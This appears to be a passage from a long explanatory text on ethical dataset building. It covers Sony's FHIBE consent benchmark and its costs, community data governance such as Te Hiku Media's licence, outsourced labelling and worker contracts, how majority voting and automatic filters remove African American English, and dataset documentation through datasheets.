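In November 2025, Sony AI, a research arm of the Japanese electronics company, released the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE, pronounced "Feebee"). It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Developers can use it to check whether a system that detects faces or body positions works worse for some groups. Xiang and colleagues described it in *Nature*.

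Participants submitted photographs of themselves through data vendors. They reported their own ancestry, pronouns, skin tone and other attributes, so labellers didn't have to guess them. The invitation had to state the pay range, the plan to publish the images, and risks such as deepfakes. The project also barred vendors from paying people to recruit their friends, and from giving anyone more than technical help with sign-up, in case participants felt rushed through the consent form.

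The median payment to the people photographed was 12 times the local minimum wage for the estimated time. This is generous, but if a submission took twice as long as estimated, the multiple would be six. The multiple also depends on the local minimum wage, and over 70% of the images come from lower-middle-income economies, where minimum wages are low in dollars.

*Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) sets out the terms of withdrawal. Participants can ask Sony to delete some or all of their data at any time, and they keep their payment. Sony has 30 days to act. It then publishes a new version without the withdrawn images. Because Sony records who downloads the data, it can email every registered user to tell them to delete the old version. A user who ignores the email would be breaking the terms, but Sony might never find out. Participants also agreed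 that withdrawal would not affect publications or technology that others had already derived from their images.

#### What consent cost

Sony paid vendors nearly $308,500 for 28,703 images, or $10.75 each. It kept 36% of them, which raises the price to about $30 per published image. Quality checks, legal services and the data platform cost around $450,000 more, bringing the total to about $74 per published image, or $383 for each person shown. These figures exclude the cost of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project, at least part-time, over two to three years.

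| Step | Images |
|---|---|
| Delivered by vendors | 28,703 |
| Removed for poor quality or failure to meet the specification | 6,868 |
| Removed for problems with consent or copyright forms | 5,855 |
| Removed as possibly submitted by someone else | 3,848 |
| Published | 10,318 |

Most of the remaining difference probably comes from trimming groups that had more images than the design required. One image in five had a fault in its consent or copyright paperwork (third row of the table), even though Sony had vetted the vendors and designed the consent form. A company that accepts a vendor's assurance without checking the files is probably using some images that nobody had the right to sell.

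Good pay also attracted fraud. Vendors paid more for groups that were hard to recruit, such as older people, and some people appear to have submitted pictures of strangers. Sony's staff searched the web for matches and removed images from 1,718 people. They then checked a random sample of 400 of the remaining 2,017 people and found pictures of 14 of them online. They removed those 14, but at the same rate of 3.5%, about 57 of the people they did not check would also have pictures online. Some of these may be honest participants who had also posted their photographs elsewhere.

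The voice assistant team would face the same problem if it paid group B $150 an hour and group A $50. Some speakers of the mainstream dialect might imitate the other dialect for the extra money. Recruiting through people who know the dialect would catch more imitators than an automated check would.

#### Whether others could copy it

FHIBE shows that a company can obtain detailed consent from people in dozens of countries, but only on a scale suited to testing. Sony forbids users to train models on the images, except for methods that detect or reduce bias. At $30 an image, a million training images would cost $30 million, and a billion would cost $30 billion. Later projects could reuse the forms and software, which would reduce fixed costs but not payments to participants.

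FHIBE is also less varied than scraped collections in some ways. Xiang and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi score, which roughly estimates how many distinct kinds of image a dataset contains. FHIBE scored 70, compared with 86 to 151 for three scraped datasets and 29 to 42 for two earlier datasets collected with consent. People who photograph themselves for a project tend to stand close to the camera and in the middle of the frame. Models often performed better on FHIBE than on scraped images, so a good result on FHIBE may overstate how well a system works in the street.

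Nearly all of this information comes from Sony, which has an interest in presenting the project well, though its staff also reported the fraud and the failures. The project had unusual backing because its leader, Alice Xiang, is Sony Group's global head of AI governance, according to AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025). A researcher without that position would probably have struggled to get $750,000 for 10,000 photographs.

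### Giving a community control

Individual consent does not cover people who are affected by data about other members of their group. If 1,000 speakers of African American English sell their recordings, the buyer can build a system that recognises or imitates millions of others who were never asked. Hanley and colleagues suggest that stewardship and collective governance may suit brain data better than ownership and copyright. Several arrangements give a group some control over other kinds of data, and they differ most in whether the group can refuse its use.

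An advisory board usually cannot block a company's plan. Its members comment and the company decides, so their only real sanction is to resign publicly. The company gets advice and some credibility, while the community benefits only from the advice the company chooses to adopt. The format works at the largest companies because it requires so little of them.

In a data trust, trustees manage members' data rights and have a legal duty to act in the members' interest. They can turn down a buyer for the whole membership, and the members receive any payment. This addresses a weakness in privacy law, which, according to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, gives individuals rights but no means of acting together. They find that some collective schemes are emerging, but that none yet combines scale with strong enforcement. The revenue share at *Le Monde* suggests that bargaining works where a union already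 exists. Dialect speakers have no such body and would have to build one before they could negotiate.

Indigenous data sovereignty is the principle that Indigenous peoples have the right to govern data about their members, lands and languages. Under this principle, a nation or a body it authorises can refuse a researcher's request even if individual members are willing to take part. In the late 1990s, First Nations in Canada developed a widely used version called OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession). They have run large health surveys under OCAP, so the principle works at national scale for research. It has much less force against a company that scrapes the web, because the company never asks for access.

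#### Te Hiku Media's licence

The best-known attempt to apply these ideas to training data comes from Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand. In 2018 it asked people to read sentences aloud in te reo Māori, the Māori language. About 2,500 people recorded 310 hours of speech in ten days, according to Karen Hao's *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people* (MIT Technology Review, 2022). Few paid projects collect speech so quickly. Te Hiku most likely managed it because people already trusted the broadcaster and cared about the language. It used the recordings to build its own speech recogniser.

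Te Hiku acts as guardian of the recordings and does not claim to own them. Its licence takes its name from *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori concept of guardianship, and allows access only for projects that benefit Māori people. Te Hiku turned down an American company that wanted to buy speech data. The benefits go to speakers of the language, as transcription and teaching tools.

The arrangement has worked well for one language with a respected institution behind it, but the licence binds only those who need the licensed recordings. It could not stop others from using different ones. The published list of training data for OpenAI's Whisper speech recogniser, released in 2022, included 1,381 hours of recordings from the web labelled as Māori, more than four times as much as Te Hiku's campaign had gathered. Some of the labels may have been wrong.

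Howard University's agreement with Google takes a similar approach. Howard controls the licensing, so it can refuse other companies, but a speaker who objects to Google has to rely on the university's judgement.

#### BigScience

BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers, tested community governance on a much larger dataset. In 2021 and 2022 it built BLOOM, an openly available language model that covers 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (Jernite et al., 2022) proposed a network for managing the text. Libraries, publishers and other custodians would keep their own collections or place them with a trusted host. Model builders would apply for access under a contract, and a separate organisation would coordinate the rules. A custodian could refuse access, or withdraw later, without breaking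 up the network.

The project had to train its model before it could build most of this. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon et al., 2022) describes the 1.6 terabytes of text that the project used. About 62% came from sources that participants, many of them speakers of the languages, had chosen and documented. The other 38% came from OSCAR, a filtered collection of scraped web pages. Some of the chosen sources were also websites, which participants could choose without asking the people who wrote them.

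BigScience succeeded in letting speakers help select text at scale, but only partly succeeded in letting people refuse its use. It mainly benefited researchers and speakers of languages that commercial models had neglected. Although the volunteer project had designed an alternative to scraping, over a third of its data still came from scraping, which suggests that profit is not the only source of pressure to scrape.

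#### Who speaks for the group

Collective control is difficult because members of a group disagree, a problem that individual consent avoids. A board of elders might refuse a project that younger speakers want, or a university might approve one that many local residents dislike. Māori institutions have recognised ways of settling such questions, but speakers of African American English live all over the United States and have no common governing body.

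Requiring agreement from both the community organisation and each speaker is safer than relying on either alone. The organisation could decide whether the project goes ahead and on what terms, and each speaker could then decide whether to take part. A speaker who disagrees with the organisation's approval could decline. If the organisation refuses, a speaker who wanted to take part could not, but would remain free to record for another project.

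### Whether strict consent shrinks coverage

Critics of strict consent argue that it harms the people it is meant to protect. Groups with good reason to distrust technology companies may refuse more often, which leaves them out of the data and gives them worse products. FHIBE offers some support for this. Its rules excluded anyone under the age of majority, people who could not pass a short English test, and residents of mainland China and of four US states, including Illinois and Texas. The states were probably excluded because their privacy laws can impose heavy penalties on companies that mishandle face data. Older people were also under-represented, and when the researchers grouped people by age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone together, the median group had only nine images.

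Refusals can distort a speech dataset in the same way. Suppose 60% of group A agree to record for the voice assistant, but only 30% of group B. If the team invites customers at random, group B's share of the speakers falls from 5% to 2.6%. To find 214 people from group B who will each record an hour, the team has to invite about 713, compared with 357 if they agreed as often as group A. At $20 for each person approached, the extra invitations cost about $7,100, much less than the $32,000 the team already plans to spend on group B's recordings.

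More invitations won't help if the people who refuse speak differently from those who agree. Speakers with the strongest dialect features might also be the most wary of the company, in which case even 214 hours would leave them out. The team could offer better terms, or recruit through an organisation that people trust, as Howard and Te Hiku did. It could also ask people why they refused. If most fear that the company will clone their voices, a binding promise not to do so may bring in more speakers than a higher fee.

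Scraping often covers these groups poorly, which also weakens the objection. Xiang and colleagues found that Africa supplied 44.7% of FHIBE's images but only about 3% of those in COCO, a widely used scraped dataset, while North America supplied 6% of FHIBE's and 48% of COCO's. A team that pays people for images can collect them in places where few pictures are posted online.

The objection is much stronger for large collections of text. Nobody could contact every author of a billion web pages, and a rule that required it would leave publishers with big archives as the main sources, and their writers may be less diverse than those on the web. For such data, an opt-out with real notice may be the most a builder can achieve. The objection is weaker for faces and voices, because they identify people directly and data from a few thousand willing participants can be enough to show that a system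 is unfair.

Strict consent rules create a gap in the data when people cannot give valid consent themselves. FHIBE contains no children, so developers cannot use it to test whether a face detector in a car or a school fails on them. A separate study could fill that gap with the agreement of parents and the children themselves, and with tighter control over who receives the images. Scraping family photographs would be cheaper, but the children would have no say.

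## Contracting out collection and labelling

Many companies hire a vendor to transcribe the recordings. Suppose a linguist on the voice assistant team knows that "She happy" is a complete sentence in African American English. She tells the vendor that workers should write down what speakers say without correcting the grammar. Several people will pass this instruction on before it reaches the transcribers, and she will probably never speak to most of them.

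### From the client's email to the worker's screen

The vendor's project manager turns the email into guidelines with examples. A team leader explains them to the workers, sometimes in another language, and reviewers check the work against them. Some vendors also pass the work between offices. *Making Data Work Count* describes an Indian company whose Bangalore headquarters won projects and passed them to six centres in smaller cities and towns. At any of these steps, someone who doesn't know the dialect can change the instruction while trying to improve it, for example by adding that transcripts must be in correct English.

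Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, studied how such instructions are passed on. In 2019 they spent several weeks at two image-labelling companies, one in Buenos Aires with about 200 data workers and one in Sofia with three salaried staff and about 60 freelancers. They also held 24 interviews, including some with managers at larger vendors and staff at a Berlin company that buys labelled images.

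In one Sofia project, a client wanted labelled faces for a recognition system on mobile phones. The client emailed instructions to mark each face as male or female, assign an age group, and choose one of seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino or "Afroamerican". About 98% of the labelling company's workers were refugees from the Middle East, and the list had no Middle Eastern option. Yet the worker who managed the project said that nobody had asked him a question about it. When the interviewer doubted that anyone could judge age from a photograph, he said "Everything is clear!" after zooming in on the skin around a person's eyes.

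Earlier researchers often blamed biased labels on individual workers' prejudices. Miceli and colleagues argue that the client's categories matter more, because workers mostly accept them as obvious and refer doubts to their superiors. In Buenos Aires, a question went from the worker to a reviewer, then to a team leader, the quality department and finally the client. A prospective client there once let a team invent its own categories for vehicles at a petrol station. The workers found this harder than following rules, and the quality analyst tried to guess what the client would value.

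Both companies recruited from poor or refugee communities, and the researchers chose them partly because they expected conflicts over power to be easier to see there. Many of the Sofia workers spoke limited English, so they may have had doubts they could not express in an interview. The chain of command is the best-supported finding, because the managers at larger vendors described similar layers of control. It is less certain whether transcribers defer as readily as image labellers, since most of the 25 Indian workers interviewed for *Whose AI Dream?* (2022) also labelled images or video, mainly for the car industry.

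### What the client gets back

The linguist gets back a file with one transcript of each clip and perhaps a score for how often workers agreed. The file doesn't show who transcribed a clip, what they earned, or whether two workers argued about it before a reviewer chose the final version. *The Problems with Proxies* (2024) points out that data workers are best placed to explain how a dataset was compiled, but that clients more often treat them as possible sources of bias. Practitioners told Gopinath and colleagues that teams were responsible for single sources, models or checks and nobody was responsible for the whole chain, so a defect could pass through several stages that each looked correct.

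Published research has the same gaps. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology published between 2018 and 2025. The papers often reported how researchers recruited labellers and how much work the labellers did, but often left out pay, demographics, language proficiency, training and how researchers settled disagreements. Reporting improved over the period but remained uneven. The model's answers matched a set of expert-checked answers about as well as human coders' answers matched one another, so the broad pattern is credible even if individual entries are wrong.

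Large AI companies also disclose little about their labellers. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examined public documents on six families of language models from five companies. It found mostly clear accounts of how labellers compared or rated a model's answers, but limited information on how companies selected and trained them or how labellers' backgrounds might have affected the results. The companies may well hold this information privately, but customers and researchers cannot tell from the public documents whose preferences shaped a model.

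### What it costs a worker to ask

Paying per item can reduce the hourly earnings of workers who take the time to be accurate. Suppose the vendor pays transcribers 4 cents a clip. A clip of mainstream English takes 45 seconds, so a worker earns $3.20 an hour. A worker unfamiliar with African American English has to replay clips of it, which takes 90 seconds per clip and halves their earnings to $1.60 an hour. They can keep the higher rate by listening once and typing "She is happy", and they earn nothing for time spent questioning the guidelines.

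The Sofia company paid its freelancers per picture, and several workers said the short deadlines were difficult to meet. Salaried workers don't lose pay when a clip takes longer, but a salary doesn't guarantee decent pay. The Buenos Aires company hired its workers as employees, with benefits, but paid them $1.70 an hour, the legal minimum, which left them well below the poverty line.

Speed also matters when workers correct a machine's first draft. If a speaker says "She happy", a speech recogniser may write "She is happy", and the worker has to notice the extra word and delete it. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on labelling in *The Consensus Trap* and found that people tend to confirm a machine's plausible suggestion because disagreeing takes more effort. They also describe workers who guess what the client wants because they fear that an honest answer will go unpaid.

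#### Contracts recovered under European law

Employment terms can also discourage questions, but workers may not have a copy of them. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026) describes how five workers in Kenya and Nigeria used the GDPR to seek these documents from two outsourcing companies, Teleperformance, which has its headquarters in Paris, and Sama, a San Francisco company with offices in the Netherlands. The GDPR lets people request a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them, and it applies to organisations established in the EU even when the person lives elsewhere.

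The process lasted from November 2024 to March 2025. Teleperformance took requests through an online form, then sent one worker a new procedure with a broken link, so the worker had to go back to the form. Four of the five workers eventually received a contract or appointment letter, and the two Sama workers also received their non-disclosure agreements. One agreement arrived without its second page, which contained clauses 4 to 11 of 17, and the worker had to ask again.

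One man worked as a content moderator, deciding whether posts broke a platform's rules, but his contract called him a "Swahili customer service representative". His salary was 30,000 Kenyan shillings (about $230) a month, or roughly $1.20 an hour at 45 hours a week, the shortest working week in Teleperformance's contracts. Teleperformance and Sama both offered bonuses of up to 20% of salary for meeting targets that the contracts did not state. Sama renewed one worker's contract twice for a year, then for one week, and then for three months. A one-week contract gives a worker a strong reason not to tell a team leader that the guidelines are wrong.

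Sama's non-disclosure agreements covered information about employees and the company's operations, lasted five years after the worker left, and allowed the company to seek a court order. A client has a legitimate interest in keeping its product plans secret, but terms this broad could also deter a worker from telling the client's linguist that reviewers are "correcting" group B's grammar.

Five people are too few to show what is normal. These five moderated content, and several were active in a union campaign. The contracts are still better evidence of what the companies required than anyone's memory of the terms.

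#### Seventeen firms and 81 workers

The same group of researchers and union members studied the wider industry in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026) and identified 17 firms that moderate content or label data. Six have their headquarters in Africa, five in North America and four in Europe. Ten currently run offices in Africa, across 43 of its 55 countries, and some of the others hire African workers remotely. Vendors sometimes describe this work only as call-centre services, so a client may not know where its labels come from. The map is a useful list of companies but a poor guide to their size, as it lists one of them as having more than three million employees.

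Pidoux and colleagues also surveyed 81 workers through the union's network. Of the 63 who answered a question about problems at work, 56 reported low pay, 52 feared reprisals for speaking up, 42 mentioned strict confidentiality agreements and 40 said expectations were unclear. Of the 58 who answered a question about pay, 47 earned $500 a month or less, compared with a Kenyan average of $590. Nearly all the respondents who gave a location were in Kenya, 67 of the 81 were out of work at the time, and only 21 had labelled data. Workers with grievances were probably more likely to hear of the survey and complete it, so the true proportions may be lower. But even if far fewer workers fear reprisals, a client can't assume that those who stay silent agree.

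### Why clients rarely plan for diverse labellers

A client could decide in advance that some of its transcribers should speak the dialect. In *Annotator Diversity in Data Practices*, Kapania and Taylor (2023) surveyed 44 AI practitioners and conducted 16 interviews to find out why so few clients do this. Practitioners had nuanced ideas about how labellers' backgrounds affect their judgements, but rarely designed the work with this in mind. In *A hunt for the Snark* (Wang, 2023), one of the researchers explains that most survey respondents thought diversity affected dataset quality, but few used it when recruiting.

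Some practitioners thought their tasks had a single right answer, so any trained worker would do. Many of those who thought the choice of worker mattered could not act on that belief, because a platform or vendor did the hiring and told them little about the workers. Privacy rules also limited what they could ask. Turnaround times were tight, and practitioners often resolved inconsistent labels themselves without asking the labellers. When they did choose labellers for their background, they usually relied on a rough substitute such as location or language. A group of "English speakers in the United States", for example, could include no one who speaks African American English.

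The sample is small, and surveys like this attract people interested in the topic, so practitioners in general may plan even less. The study is more useful for explaining why they plan so little. It suggests that a training course on the value of diversity would change little, because many of the respondents already accept it. They need the vendor to tell them who is in the pool, and they need time in the schedule to act on that information.

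### How five labellers outvote a dialect

Clients often buy several labels for each item and keep the most common one. Suppose five workers listen to a clip and decide whether the speaker said "She happy" or "She's happy". Assume that workers who speak the dialect always hear the sentence correctly and the others always add the "is". If 20% of a large pool speaks the dialect and the vendor picks five people at random, the chance that at least three of them are speakers is:

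10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 5.8%

The dataset therefore gets the sentence right on about one clip in 17. On another 61%, one or two speakers take part but are outvoted. If speakers made up half the pool, they would win the vote on half the clips.

A manager who buys more labels per clip to improve quality makes the result worse, because the speakers' answer, which is the correct one, is less likely to be kept. It is kept 20% of the time with one worker per clip, 10.4% with three and 1.2% with eleven.

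Majority voting is popular because it works very well on careless mistakes. If every worker slips at random on 20% of clips, a majority of five is wrong on only 5.8% of them. By the same calculation, if 20% of workers speak the dialect and clips are assigned at random, dialect speakers form the majority on only 5.8% of clips. A manager can't tell from the votes alone whether the outvoted workers were careless or spoke the dialect.

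Real groups are less neatly divided. If speakers hear the sentence correctly 90% of the time and everyone else does 30% of the time, a majority vote of five random workers is right on about 35% of clips, while a majority vote of three speakers is right on 97%.

Munir and colleagues say that majority voting typically defaults to a Western, white, male perspective. That seems too general, since the majority in a Nairobi labelling office is not white. A vote there favours what most of the workers think, or what most of them believe the client wants.

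#### When the quality check dismisses the experts

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications for *Data Annotation as Measurement* and interviewed ten North American researchers who had labelled data, nine of whom had also managed such projects. Most of the interviewees calculated how often labellers agreed and aimed for a high figure. Several admitted that high agreement doesn't make labels correct, but thought other people would not accept their data without it. Three needed a single label for each item even though they believed some items were truly ambiguous.

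The interviews and the literature suggested five sources of bad labels: workers who ignore the instructions, unclear instructions, items that lack the necessary information, questions whose answers depend on personal values, and labellers who are the wrong kind of person for the task. Retraining workers helps mainly with the first. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which managers often treated all low agreement between labellers as worker error, and rejected large numbers of people and refused to pay them.

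This can remove dialect speakers from the pool. Suppose one clip in ten contains a dialect feature and all workers agree on the other nine. In the five-person vote above, a dialect speaker sides with the majority on 18% of the dialect clips, so their overall agreement rate is 91.8%, compared with 99.7% for a worker who doesn't speak the dialect. A vendor that drops everyone below 95% would dismiss all the dialect speakers and no one else, and its quality report would show near-perfect agreement.

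Before doing this, the vendor can run an inexpensive test by giving the same workers some of the clips again a few weeks later. Someone who is guessing will often change their answer, whereas a speaker of the dialect will probably hear "She happy" both times. Consistent disagreement doesn't prove that the worker is right, but it is a good reason to listen to the clip. Harvey and colleagues report that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a large archive of language research measured this kind of consistency.

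#### What other rules cost

Suppose the team has 10,000 clips with dialect features. The vendor charges 10 cents for a label from anyone in its pool and 20 cents for one from a confirmed speaker of the dialect. If speakers always label correctly, as originally assumed, the options compare as follows.

| Rule | Cost | Clips on which the speakers' answer survives |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five random workers | $5,000 | 5.8% |
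| Five random workers, all labels kept | $5,000 | 67%, beside the other answer |
| One speaker and four random workers, all labels kept | $6,000 | 100%, beside the other answer |
| Majority of three speakers | $6,000 | 100%, as the only answer |

Keeping every label costs almost nothing extra at the time, but a third of the clips are not heard by any speaker. The team also has to record which labels came from speakers, or a lone "She happy" will look like a mistake. Keeping every label also postpones a decision, because a developer who trains on the labels must either choose one answer or teach the model to predict a range of answers.

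Sending the clips to speakers of the dialect is the best choice here, because labelling them correctly depends on knowing the dialect. This is easy to arrange for recordings whose speakers have stated their dialect, but harder for web text, which someone must first sort by dialect. Having few speakers may also delay the project. If only ten workers in a pool of 50 speak the dialect, those ten must produce all 30,000 labels.

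Judgements about offence are harder. Members of a group may recognise an insult that others miss, but sending them every suspected insult means paying them to read abuse about themselves all day. They may also disagree with each other, so it makes sense to keep all their labels. Munir and colleagues cite research on "jury learning", in which a developer chooses the mix of people whose judgements a model should predict. Changing the mix altered 14% of decisions about whether a comment was toxic. A team could spend most of its money on items like those and use ordinary voting for the rest. It could also let labellers discuss them, as journalists and activists did in the workshops on news of gender-related violence that Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reimagining Data Work*.

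### Filters that discard African American English

Automatic filters can remove the dialect even when workers transcribe it properly. Vendors may compare each human transcript with a speech recogniser's version and reject clips where the two differ too much. If the worker types "She happy" and the recogniser produces "She is happy", the recogniser has added one word to a two-word sentence, a difference of 50%. A vendor with a 20% limit would discard the clip, and the worker might lose the payment for it.

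An engineer in the car industry told Gopinath and colleagues about a related method. The team trains a model on its labelled data, runs it over all the data, and assumes a label is wrong wherever the model's error is unusually high. This finds mistakes on a scale no human reviewer could match. But a model trained on little African American English would also have high error on correct transcripts of it, and reviewers might then introduce mistakes into them.

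*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge and colleagues, 2021) measured what a word filter removed from the web text used to build the C4 collection. The filter discarded 42% of the documents whose language most resembled African American English, compared with 6.2% of those that most resembled white American English. A statistical model identified the dialects, so some documents were in the wrong group, but such errors are unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference.

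Organisations can remedy this by counting how many items a filter would remove from each group before deleting anything, and by having a speaker of the dialect check a sample. Checking 200 rejected speech clips at 20 cents each would cost $40.

Crowdsourcing more dialect data is a poor substitute for this. Harvey and colleagues mention a crowdsourced set of tweets that pairs African American English with mainstream English. Researchers who examined it by hand found enough problems that they decided not to use it.

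### Guidelines rewritten for political reasons

Workers defer to guidelines that the public never sees, so a client can edit them to change how hundreds of people judge race or gender. Leaked documents have revealed two relevant cases since 2025.

In September 2025 Politico reported on guidelines for data workers in Barcelona who rated an Apple language model's answers for a subcontractor, TransPerfect. According to Politico, a version from March 2025, two months after President Trump returned to office, no longer listed intolerance as a harmful behaviour, dropped references to systemic racism, and classed diversity policies as controversial. Apple denied that it had changed its policy. The two versions are good evidence that the wording changed, but a political motive is an inference from the timing.

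Business Insider reported in February 2025 that xAI, the company that makes the chatbot Grok, had used training documents to instruct its data workers to look out for "woke ideology" and to avoid subjects such as racism unless a user raised them. The political aim was explicit. But the report described how xAI introduced new workers to the job, and did not compare the documents with an earlier version.

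Both cases concern how a chatbot should talk about race, and neither shows a client altering the racial or gender categories that workers assign to people. Such a change would be hard to detect from outside, and someone comparing labels from before and after it could mistake the effect of the new guidelines for a change in the world. If the client stored a dated copy of each version of the guidelines with the labels, its own staff could at least see what had happened.

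### What a client can put in the contract

The client pays for the work, so it can set conditions that no individual worker could win. After working with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, Google DeepMind released guidance in 2022 for its research teams on hiring data workers. Under the guidance, teams should pay everyone above the local living wage, run a pilot first, choose workers suited to the task, give them tested instructions, and communicate with them regularly. These rules are sensible, and a smaller company could adopt most of them. However, a published rule is weaker evidence of what workers are paid than a payslip, so a contract also needs a way to check that the rules are followed.

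| Clause | What the contract could require | How the client could check |
|---|---|---|
| Pay floor | An hourly minimum for all time worked, including for subcontractors' staff | Anonymised payslips, and timings from the pilot |
| Worker demographics | Optional questions, with answers reported only as totals | Compare the totals with the groups in the data |
| Objections | A direct line to the client, with a reply in three days and an exception in the non-disclosure agreement | Count the objections and the changes that follow |
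| Paid time | Wages for training, reading guidelines, asking questions and taking breaks | Ask a sample of workers |

The pay floor should be hourly because a price per clip doesn't show how much workers earn per hour. It is also the most expensive of these clauses. Suppose that transcribing an hour of speech takes six hours and that the client raises pay from $2 to $5 an hour. The increase costs about $3,900 for group B's 214 hours of recordings and about $28,300 for all 1,573 hours in the plan with the 8% limit. The larger sum is more than a quarter of a $100,000 recording budget. If the client adds the clause without adding the money, the vendor will probably either deliver fewer hours or pay workers less than it promised.

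*CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) is a good starting point for the questions about demographics. It prompts clients to consider which communities a dataset will affect, whether those communities are represented among the labellers, and whether some perspectives should carry more weight. Workers who fear dismissal may not feel free to leave a question blank, so somebody other than their manager should collect the answers. For the transcripts, the client needs only the number of dialect speakers, such as nine in a pool of 50, and a way for the vendor to send those speakers the right clips.

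A channel for objections is useful only if workers dare to use it. The contract should state that workers may discuss their pay, hours and instructions with the client, and that the vendor will pay for completed work even when a worker's label differs from the majority's. The client could also ask workers to find faults in the guidelines during the paid pilot, so that criticism becomes part of the job. If 50 people then work for two months without asking a question, as nearly happened with the face labels in Sofia, the client should call a few of them.

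Outside pressure can improve conditions, but the improvement may not last. Fairwork, a research project that scores companies on how they treat workers, initially found that Sama met none of its standards. After discussions with the researchers, Sama made 24 policy changes and scored five out of ten in 2023. Tighanimine and colleagues report that the score had fallen to three by the 2024/2025 evaluation. A client that checked conditions only when signing the contract would have missed this decline, so clients should have the right to see payslips and speak to workers for as long as the work continues.

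## Documenting and reviewing the dataset

Suppose the vendor delivers good transcripts and the voice assistant team gets the data it planned: 1,359 hours of speech from group A and 214 from group B, at about an hour per speaker. Most developers who will use these recordings didn't help make them. They can't tell from the audio what the speakers agreed to, or whether anyone who knows the dialect checked the transcripts, so the team has to document both.

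### What a datasheet asks

A datasheet is a structured document that states why and how people made a dataset, what it contains and how others should use it. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) borrowed the idea from electronics, where each component comes with a sheet listing its test results and recommended uses. Their list has 51 questions: three on why the dataset exists, 16 on what it contains, 11 on how the team collected it, three on how they cleaned and labelled it, five on its uses, six on distribution and seven on maintenance.

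The table shows two sets of invented answers for the voice assistant's dataset.

| Question, shortened | Empty answer | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the dataset identify demographic groups, and in what numbers? | "Yes, speakers are diverse." | "Speakers named their own dialect. Group B has 214 speakers, of whom nine are over 60." |
| Did the people consent? | "Yes." | "All signed the attached form, which covers speech recognition but not voice cloning. We phoned 50 speakers, and 46 could say what they had agreed to." |
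| Who did the work, and what were they paid? | "A vendor." | "The vendor used 50 transcribers. The nine who speak the dialect transcribed all of group B's clips. Everyone earned at least $5 an hour, which we checked against payslips." |
| Are there tasks it should not be used for? | "No." | "Do not use it to guess ethnicity from a voice. We have not tested it for older speakers of group B." |
| Will anyone update it? | "As needed." | "The data manager removes withdrawn recordings within 30 days and emails all registered users. We have funding for this until December 2028." |

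Most of the short answers may well be true, and a hurried reviewer could tick off every question. But the same answers would also fit a dataset with two hours of group B's speech. A developer building a product for care homes can see from the longer answers that nine older speakers are too few. A reviewer can also check the longer answers more easily, by asking for the payslips or reading the consent form.

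### Why practitioners give short answers

*Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (Heger, Marquis and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest account of how people in industry answer these questions. In the summer of 2020, the researchers interviewed 14 practitioners from four teams at one large technology company. Between two interviews, they gave each participant a 15-page form with all 51 questions to answer about a dataset the participant had recently worked with.

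The researchers analysed 11 forms, and only one was detailed throughout. The person who completed it spent five to six hours, much of it noting where the company already kept the information. The others spent between 30 minutes and three hours. Many left a question blank if they didn't know the answer, and only one asked a colleague to confirm anything.

Participants did worst on the questions about harm. Asked whether there were tasks for which nobody should use the dataset, five people wrote some version of "no", and others listed only uses that policies or regulations already prohibited. Participants did not connect the form with responsible AI until the interviewers prompted them, sometimes more than once. Even a participant trained as a team's responsible AI contact mentioned it only after a prompt.

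One reason is that participants understood a question about proper use as a question about permission. They wanted to know whether the company's privacy policy allowed a use, which is easier to establish than whether the use might hurt someone. One participant said that they "cannot predict the future". A second reason is that knowledge was split between teams. People who trained models on processed data often didn't know how a colleague had collected it, and trusted that the colleague had followed the rules. A third reason is the reward system. One participant said, "My job is to ship stuff. Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork."

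The study is weak evidence about how people answer a datasheet that their employer requires and gives them time to complete, because the exercise was artificial. Completing the form was optional and unpaid, and nobody had shortened it to suit the dataset, although Gebru and colleagues recommend doing so. The form was designed for fixed datasets, but ten of the 14 participants chose data that arrives continuously. Two of the study's five authors had also helped write the original datasheet proposal, so they had some reason to look for problems that a better form could solve.

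Good datasheets seem to help the people who read them. Heger and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which Boyd gave data scientists and engineers a dataset and a hypothetical task. Those who also received a datasheet raised ethical issues earlier and more often. But Boyd wrote that datasheet, and most of the 11 forms from the company would have given a reader much less to notice.

Heger and colleagues suggest that the form should change according to a team's answers. For example, if a team says that its dataset identifies demographic groups, the form could show a question about whether the groups' sizes are likely to cause gaps in performance, with a link to instructions for testing this. That seems more promising than asking a busy engineer to imagine every possible harm.

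### Whether documentation has improved

Dataset builders now document more, at least when asked to. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) examined 232 papers published in the NeurIPS datasets track from 2021 to 2023. About 58% discussed social concerns, compared with 12% of papers in scientific data journals, and 65% discussed limits on how far results would generalise, compared with 8%. The NeurIPS track encourages authors to attach documentation, which probably explains part of the difference. Machine-learning researchers had also been hearing about biased datasets for several years, which may explain another part.

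The documents are often incomplete. Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens*, evaluated 25 datasets from the same track and found that six had no datasheet or similar document. For the other 19, some authors had altered the standard template, leaving out important questions, and some answers were ambiguous or impossible to verify.

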